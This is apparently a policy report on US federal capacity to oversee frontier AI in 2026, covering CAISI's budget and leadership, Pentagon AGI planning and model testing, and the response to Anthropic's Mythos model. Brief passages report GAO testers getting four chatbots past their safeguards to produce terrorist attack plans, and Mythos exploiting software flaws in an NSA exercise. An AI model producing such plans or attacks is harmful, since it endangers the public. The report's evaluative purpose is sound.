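The loan covered CAISI only through September, and on 8 November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the office's allocation at $10 million a year. Unless something has replaced the loan, CAISI has a third less money than it had the year before.

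The administration has asked for more. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's total to $27 million. It would also pay for 34 new AI positions in the NIST programme that includes CAISI. If most of them went to CAISI, its staff would roughly double. (In *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from June, Gates and Szakal (2026) give $28 million. The difference seems to come from about $1 million in routine adjustments to the base budget.)

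Congress has been slower. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0, according to its own record, to approve the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration had requested, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number. Transformer attributes the low figure to House rules, which keep such bills below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

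More money has support in both Congress and the White House. The committee's chairman promised to work on the amount. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to a headline on FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. But there has been no public sign of a floor vote since June, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

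Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire an independent auditor certified by CAISI. This would give CAISI legal authority over the auditors, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer judged in July that this provision had left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

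### Two departures and an order to stop publishing

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The second, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Fall resigned on 20 July, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

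Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure and said it would announce a successor in the coming weeks. By 8 November it had not appointed one. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since July. Raman is a mechanical engineer and former university dean who joined NIST only in June. He also has to run the rest of the agency, which has a $1.8 billion budget.

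In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The news came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The two decisions may be connected, because a public report on which model is best at breaking into banks would interest criminals as well as bank security teams.

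Secrecy makes less sense for some of CAISI's other work, such as warning businesses about insecure models. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The administration's budget request, prepared before the order, included $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models."

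The order appears to still be in effect. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. There has been no public sign since then that CAISI has resumed publishing. DualChem does not show that the order has ended, because Scale published it. CAISI's experts can still inform officials who receive their findings privately, but hospitals, state governments and many legislators' staff have lost a source they could read themselves.

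The White House has also recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more influence, and perhaps more money, to an office that nobody had to listen to. Both could turn out to be true, and CAISI's staff may learn which findings are unwelcome.

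In early October President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). A new White House body can coordinate agencies, but it adds expertise only if it hires AI experts.

### Expertise outside CAISI

Other civilian and intelligence agencies employ people who understand AI, but almost none of them publish how many work on frontier models.

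| Body | Role in frontier AI | Public staff figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models and develops standards | 20 to 30 (America First Policy Institute) |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on all of science | 33 positions, not only for AI (House Science Committee) |
| Rest of NIST | Measures AI performance | None found for frontier AI |
| Energy Department's national laboratories | Weapons knowledge and supercomputers | None found for frontier AI |
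| NSA | Classified tests of hacking ability | None found for frontier AI |
| CISA | Defends critical infrastructure and helps set the NSA's tests | None found for frontier AI |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Funds research | None found for frontier AI |
| GAO | Audits and tests for Congress | None found for frontier AI |
| Congress | Writes laws and oversees agencies | None found for frontier AI |

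NIST has AI specialists besides those at CAISI. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Measuring how well a model performs a task is useful to an agency that wants to buy it, but finding out how the model could help an attacker takes different tests and people who know about attacks.

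The national laboratories have many such people, including weapons scientists who can judge a model's answer about a bomb. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests jointly with departments that have this knowledge. The laboratories also take part in the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies and universities to use AI in science, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. A physicist who uses AI to design materials will learn a good deal about its strengths, but that work is closer to adopting AI than to testing models for danger.

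The NSA is the hardest agency for outsiders to assess, because the government classifies so much of its work. Executive Order 14409 gave it more responsibility than was apparent from any previous public document. Under the order, its director decides when to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers. The agency's experts in code-breaking and computer intrusion are well suited to judging a model that finds software flaws, but the order covers only hacking ability, not biological weapons.

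The intelligence agencies may not have all the AI expertise they need. The America First Policy Institute reports that they and other agencies increasingly ask CAISI for help. They may only want a second opinion, but these requests are a lot for an office with 30 employees to handle.

Using AI on classified data also requires computers on classified networks. In 2025 the military's Central Command obtained 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one such network, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much AI computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres built that year had tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. So even an analyst with a clearance and a good understanding of AI would have struggled to run large tests on classified data.

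CISA, which defends civilian networks, shares responsibility for the classified tests. Its experts know how power companies and hospitals protect their systems, so they can judge how a model's new hacking abilities would affect them. But they need access to the model to do this, and CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

DARPA mostly pays universities and companies to do research, so it can draw on more experts than it employs. The AI Action Plan recommends that it work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding and controlling AI models, though CAISI may be too small to do its share. At the State Department, a Bureau of Emerging Threats follows new technologies, but the America First Policy Institute believes it has no statutory basis and little influence over other departments.

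The officials who buy AI also have limited knowledge of it. A federal AI training programme for procurement staff had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone had about 186,000 people working in procurement. The programme did not cover how to buy commercial software.

Congress gets some technical help from GAO, its audit agency. In November 2026, GAO published the results of tests in which investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the companies' safeguards (Dille, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, 2026). The tests show that a government body without CAISI's specialist role can check companies' safeguards, but they do not establish how much such a plan adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

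Legislators otherwise depend heavily on what agencies and companies tell them. The Institute for Progress says that briefings to policymakers are infrequent, because the government has too few experts to give them, and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Obernolte, who admitted that nobody knew how much CAISI needed, is one of the members of Congress most involved in AI policy. The order to stop publishing made the problem worse by removing one of the few independent sources that congressional offices could consult without asking permission.

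### Why experts are scarce

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The General Schedule, which covers most federal professionals, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. Agencies could add bonuses, but total pay could not normally exceed $250,600. The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, about twice that limit. NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the General Schedule allows, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can approve higher pay for critical positions.

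Ethics rules add to the financial cost of joining the government. Officials must avoid financial conflicts of interest, so a researcher who joins from an AI company may have to give up most of their shares in technology companies. The rules have a good purpose, since few people would trust a test of OpenAI's models by someone who would profit from OpenAI's success. But they most affect the people who know the newest models best.

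Hiring is slow in the ordinary civil service, where managers have to rank candidates by fixed procedures. The Office of Personnel Management has authorised agencies to skip most of these procedures for technical AI jobs until 2028, and job listings show that agencies use this authority. The America First Policy Institute criticises the procedures but concedes that attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them.

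Security clearances shrink the pool of candidates further. The government normally grants them only to citizens, after an investigation that can take months. The institute says most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals, though it gives no figure. If that is even roughly right, many of the people who build frontier models could not take a job that involved classified intelligence about those models.

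Some researchers will work in government despite the lower pay. Christiano works at CAISI, and Burns was willing to. The institute observes that many leading researchers choose employers for their mission. That makes political risk more important, because researchers who take a large pay cut for the sake of the work will want to know that the work will last. Anthropic employees considering a federal job now know that the last person from the company to lead CAISI stayed for four days. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press did so anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

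### Hiring rules or a weakened government?

The America First Policy Institute blames much of the shortage on the civil service. It argues that legal protections make career officials so hard to dismiss that agencies avoid hiring unless they have to, and that good people don't want to join a slow bureaucracy that rewards them poorly. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, blames recent decisions. In her 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, she calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

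The institute is right about pay, and the government may well have lost good candidates to slow procedures for many years. The institute's argument about job protections doesn't apply well to CAISI, because the office's appropriation would pay for about as many people as it employs. Making them easier to dismiss would not have created any more positions. The institute also calls CAISI "chronically underfunded", which better explains its size.

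Some technologists are interested in federal work. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. Expressing interest is easy, and most of these people have probably never tested a frontier model. Still, the response suggests that short terms and a well-publicised programme can overcome some of the reluctance the institute describes.

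Events at CAISI give good support to Callahan's charge. The office lost two directors and an unknown number of other staff in 2026, and it stopped publishing. Civil service rules caused none of this. The most disruptive political interference so far has come from the present administration. The institute, however, worries that a future administration could divert CAISI to diversity programmes, and wants Congress to protect its mission by law.

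The wider evidence that government expertise is weakening is mixed. The White House science office grew from 24 positions in fiscal year 2025 to an estimated 33 in 2026. But according to Gates and Szakal, the administration wants to cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million in 2027, and a House version of the budget would give them slightly less. Under the administration's request, NIST's AI work would gain $17 million, while its biotechnology work, which could supply experts for testing biological risks, would lose $19 million, a third of its budget.

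## Is the Pentagon planning for far more capable AI, or only adopting today's?

So far the Pentagon has put most of its visible effort into adopting AI that companies already sell. Congress has ordered it to plan for AGI, but by the end of June 2026 no public document showed whether the committee responsible for that planning had ever met.

### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, Hegseth wants an "AI first" force in every part of the department. The strategy sets new timelines for developing AI and tells officials to measure how much new tools help with missions. It also tells them to use models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. (AI companies write usage policies to restrict what customers may do with their models.)

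Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to weapons in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In other words, the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops are less likely to fight with outdated equipment.

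This argument is reasonable for software that users can check and replace. If an office chatbot writes a bad memo, somebody can correct it, and the staff learn something about chatbots. The argument is weaker for weapons, and it gets weaker as models become more capable, because a badly aligned agent with access to military networks could do far more damage than a chatbot. Even if Hegseth is right about the balance of risks in 2026, that balance may change by 2028, and testers and planners would have to notice the change.

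On 5 June 2026, President Trump added to the pressure for speed with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days (until early October) to update their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

One provision of the memorandum also concerns future AI. It told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year to keep up with AI's changing capabilities. Under the directive, designers must allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials normally approve an autonomous weapon before development starts, and a slightly different group of three approves it again before anyone uses it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but Congress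 now requires the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver within 30 days.

### What adoption has achieved

The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, officials told GAO. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI, so a tool for a dozen clerks counts the same as one for commanders in combat. The total shows that adoption is broad but not whether it has helped.

The best-known case is Maven, which began in 2017 and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look. Palantir, a software company, built a related platform, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence with battlefield data for commanders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that adoption and investment surged this year, largely because department leaders ordered officials to turn the platform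 into a formal programme.

The Pentagon also gives its staff generative AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a task force is helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use the platform to streamline their work. There appear to be no public figures for the hours these tools have saved or the errors they have prevented, although the January strategy directed officials to measure effects on missions.

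Advana, the Pentagon's data-analysis platform, became a "victim of its own success", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, said some of Advana's many tools may not have served the department as a whole. The Pentagon has since split the platform into three programmes.

### The steering committee for AGI

Congress explicitly ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

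The committee's members are very senior. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the military's second-ranking officer. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

Congress gave them six duties. They must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. They must forecast which technologies could lead to it and assess what rival countries might do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI. They must also work out how such AI would affect American commanders and how to defend against an adversary that uses it. Finally, they must produce a strategy that covers human override, misuse, money, staff and infrastructure.

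These duties would cover much of the concern Mitre raised with the Senate in 2025. But none specifically concerns an emergency with a company's model, such as finding out three weeks before release that it gives dangerous help with viruses. The section also doesn't define AGI, so the committee would have to choose a definition before forecasting anything.

Basumallik and colleagues see some promise in the committee, because the Pentagon has used similar ones to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. They also see ways it could fail. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and it has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members could also delegate the work to subordinates, who would write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

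As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the committee existed or had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been working without public notice. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to request a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, which suggests that at least one legislator was following its progress.

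Better evidence should come by 31 January 2027, when the deputy secretary's report to Congress is due and its unclassified part must be published. The committee then has 11 months to put the report's findings into practice before it expires on 31 December 2027. The practitioners in IST's survey expect AGI around 2032, at least four years after the committee expires.

### Testing the models already in use

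Section 1533 of the same law addresses a more immediate problem by ordering a team from across the department to develop a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses or may buy. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team must set standards for performance, testing, documentation and security, and match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use. It must also create procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon would not have to repeat work that CAISI or another office had already done well.

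The timetable is slow. Congress wanted the team in place by 1 June 2026, but the testing framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. Companies will release many frontier models in that time. The presidential memorandum called for new procurement processes by October 2026, about eight months before the testing framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how officials would coordinate the two.

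A system counts as "major" only if it is in operational use, has at least 500 users in the department a year, and is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. An experimental agent that 20 officers use to plan operations would therefore be exempt from compulsory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems could be excluded.

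No public document appears to confirm that this team exists either. Congress requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of setting up the team, but not to tell the public.

### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered a more ambitious plan in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence act for fiscal year 2027. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

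The initiative would come much closer than the steering committee to preparing for an emergency. Staff would run war games about AGI crises and write response plans, including plans for working with AI developers and the operators of large computing clusters. They would then look for gaps in the department's authority, personnel and relationships that could prevent it from carrying out those plans.

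Harrigan also wants a permanent group of analysts to monitor China's progress, and a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a highly secure project. Planners would have a year to work the findings into military contingency plans.

The amendment would require at least half of the initiative's technical staff to have a graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would spend 90 days or more at leading AI companies and laboratories to keep their knowledge current. Every general, admiral and senior civilian executive would take a course on AI, including its likely future and the difficulty of controlling it.

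But the amendment provides no money, and it would give the work to an AI office that has struggled to fill its existing posts. The amendment is also only a proposal, and filing it with the House Rules Committee does not guarantee it a vote, let alone a place in the final law.

### Moving and renaming the AI office

Much of this planning would depend on the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the department and writes its guidance on responsible use. The CDAO's head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office.

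The main argument for the move is that the under secretary also oversees DARPA and other research, so one official can take AI from the laboratory to the field. The move could also reduce duplication and settle disputes over which projects to fund.

The main argument against the realignment is that CDAO has lost standing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, the Pentagon's 2021 plan for the office was meant to produce an "empowered" CDAO and reflected the higher priority of its work. Much of this work has little to do with research, such as getting incompatible databases to share information. Respondents to IST's survey considered this incompatibility a major obstacle to military AI.

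The new arrangement could also make it harder to give unwelcome advice. The head of CDAO is supposed to lead the model-assessment team but now reports to the under secretary, whose representatives sit on that team. It would be awkward for the CDAO head to write an assessment that delayed one of the under secretary's favourite projects.

The office also changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to use the administration's term for all AI.

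Since then, the office has removed most information about its leaders from its website, which listed only two in late November. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who ran the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said several senior posts were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." In a crisis, a company or a congressional office would need to know whom to call.

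### What the staffing figures show

GAO's October audit provides the most direct evidence about AI staff. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports that a 2023 memo authorised ten posts at CDAO for responsible AI, the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 CDAO had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others or add staff while the office restructured after its move. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) gives the same figures.

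The department's main council for coordinating responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

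By the department's own reasoning, these vacancies slow its adoption of AI. Its 2022 plan argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption by giving people reason to trust the tools, and CDAO officials told GAO that the responsible AI division's job was to build that trust through rigorous testing and monitoring.

Ten posts are a tiny part of the Pentagon's AI expertise. The armed services have their own specialists, and nine of the ten components GAO surveyed had set up bodies to oversee AI or taken steps to do so. The total number of AI experts is unknown because the department hasn't fully defined or identified its AI workforce. GAO recommended in an earlier report that the department assign someone to do this, and according to Bot Mutiny, GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

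The operational testing office, which independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them, has had much larger cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, arguing that redundant functions there slowed the fielding of weapons. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). (The table's rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because they leave out units the order abolished.) Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled, so the office lost fewer people than posts.

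The office also shortened its list of weapons programmes to oversee, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two. Staff told GAO they had been given too many programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

Most of these programmes are not AI projects, so the cuts are only indirect evidence about AI. But weapons increasingly contain AI, and the office lost a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies. Its cyber assessment programme, whose staff are the most likely to understand software attacks, did better, falling from ten posts to five and then recovering to nine. Congress has also barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a formal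 certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The Pentagon's total civilian workforce shrank by 10.7 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). This figure is the least informative about AI because it does not show how many AI experts, if any, were among those who left.

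In one quarter of 2025, 43.6 per cent of the people who left the Defense Department held "Technical" jobs, a label that is easy to misread. A GAO director explained in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD* (2026) that the category includes dental assistants and data entry specialists, and generally covers work below college graduate level.

The cuts could still weaken the Pentagon's general capacity, such as its ability to process contracts or hire staff. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon did not consistently analyse the cuts' effects and had no plan to learn from them. Officials said the cuts had strained capacity but also brought some early benefits, such as better organisation.

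| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI posts at CDAO | 10 authorised (2023) | 3 filled (February 2026) | AI expertise, in one small office |
| Authorised civilian posts in the operational testing office | 126 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) | Weapons testing, including weapons with AI |
| Programmes the testing office oversees | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Weapons testing, including weapons with AI |
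| All Pentagon civilians | 778,188 (December 2024) | 695,248 (January 2026) | General capacity |

### Does slow adoption lead to a rush later?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, argues that slow adoption is dangerous because it leads to rushed adoption later. A government that puts off using AI may suddenly need it in a crisis, when a rival or an attacker is already using something better. It would then have to buy whatever was available, with little time to test it and few staff who had used such tools.

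If Forethought is right, some of the Pentagon's hurry is justified. Officers who have used AI for routine work for two years should be better at spotting its mistakes than officers who first use it during a war. Congress seems to have had a similar aim when it ordered a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff at any level of technical skill can experiment without affecting real operations.

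But the Pentagon's experience also shows that a government can rush without having been slow first. Hegseth cut the testing office when no crisis forced him to, citing a need for speed, and then issued a strategy that will put more AI into use before the standard assessments are ready. Defense News reports that by February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track process that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. The office's staff worried that the armed services might use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

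Supporters of speed can cite GAO, which found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed, and can argue that soldiers find faults that formal tests overlook. Relying on soldiers to find faults is a good way to improve a tool for writing reports, but it is dangerous with a targeting system that might fail in fog. Early adoption protects against the future rush that Forethought describes only if the department learns from it, which requires people who record failures, test new versions and can stop a bad system from spreading.

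### What the Anthropic dispute means for planners

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of the few American companies that build frontier models, over the terms of a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

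On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

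Both sides raised serious concerns. The government does not want a private company to decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, and a commander cannot risk a supplier objecting halfway through a mission. But small majorities in IST's survey favoured limits similar to those Anthropic requested, so the company's position was not unusual among national security practitioners.

Planners have to allow for the Pentagon losing access to a leading model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Replacing the model takes more than a new contract, because staff also have to test the substitute, clear it for secure networks, and learn where it fails. The June memorandum's call for several vendors is therefore sensible, but each additional vendor adds more models to test.

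The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other developers that update their models can influence them in a similar way, so planners who take the argument seriously need a way to check every supplier's updates. The Air Force told GAO that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. In a separate review, Pentagon officials told GAO they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful contract terms or testing requirements, because department policy did not require it.

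The dispute could also deprive planners of information. The steering committee is supposed to forecast where AI is heading, which is hard without the developers' help, and a company fighting the Pentagon in court has less reason to volunteer early warnings.

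## How did the US government cope when AI capabilities jumped in 2026?

In April 2026, two months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Other parts of the government badly wanted to use it. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. By December, officials had also faced a public version of Mythos, AI agents that broke into real companies, and a discovery that weakened some of the internet's cryptography.

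### Mythos Preview and the call to the banks

The Treasury reacted fastest. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the hacking risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the executives happened to be in Washington already, as White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett explained in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

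Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", so the most important safeguard that week was the company's voluntary delay.

The White House set up an interagency task force, which the Institute for Progress thinks it did hastily. The institute judges that the government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level of hacking ability. Officials also received specific warning from Anthropic, which discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with them before the announcement. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. It isn't clear how much notice these conversations gave.

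Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model showed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. A planner who had extended the trend at the start of the year would have expected a model this good at exploitation in about November. Epoch AI found the practical gain in finding flaws less clear.

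The seven-month error explains little of the confusion in April. The government can take that long to hire and clear a single expert, and the hurried task force suggests that no plan was ready for the later date either. Officials also needed someone who could use Epoch's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws to tell them which problem they had. If a model mainly finds more flaws, software makers need more people to write fixes, but if it mainly speeds up attacks, hospitals and banks have less time to install the fixes that already exist.

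### CISA's two-month wait

By 21 April more than 40 companies and organisations had access to Mythos, Axios reported. The NSA was using it, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it. But CISA did not have access, even though power companies and banks often ask the agency which threats to deal with first.

Several officials were trying to widen access. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury were both negotiating with Anthropic, and even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security. Axios also reported that Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, and that both sides tried to keep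 the Pentagon dispute separate. But the White House budget office had no plans to change its policy on access, a spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026), even though the government's chief information officer had told agencies by email that the administration was looking into Mythos.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in early June, about two months after the announcement. Cairncross's office had still not set clear parameters for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reports the same complaint from technology chiefs at other agencies. Officials had discussed letting CISA coordinate use of the model to scan every agency's networks, according to Washington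 Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). It is unclear whether CISA ever did so.

The reason for the delay is also unclear, but CISA was in a weak position to press its case. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, had no permanent director, and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. One industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said companies no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with, and another described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so a fully staffed agency might also have struggled. In May, CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

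The government also found that it was competing with other customers. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because of possible misuse and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). But by June, about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026).

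### Senator Warner's remark about classified systems

The most alarming claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said on 11 June that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner was repeating what General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had said in a private briefing, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

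Social media users spread Warner's remark as news that an AI had hacked the NSA, which is false. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing a controlled exercise in which the NSA used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who had published the remark, confirmed the quotation was accurate but said it had lost its context as it spread.

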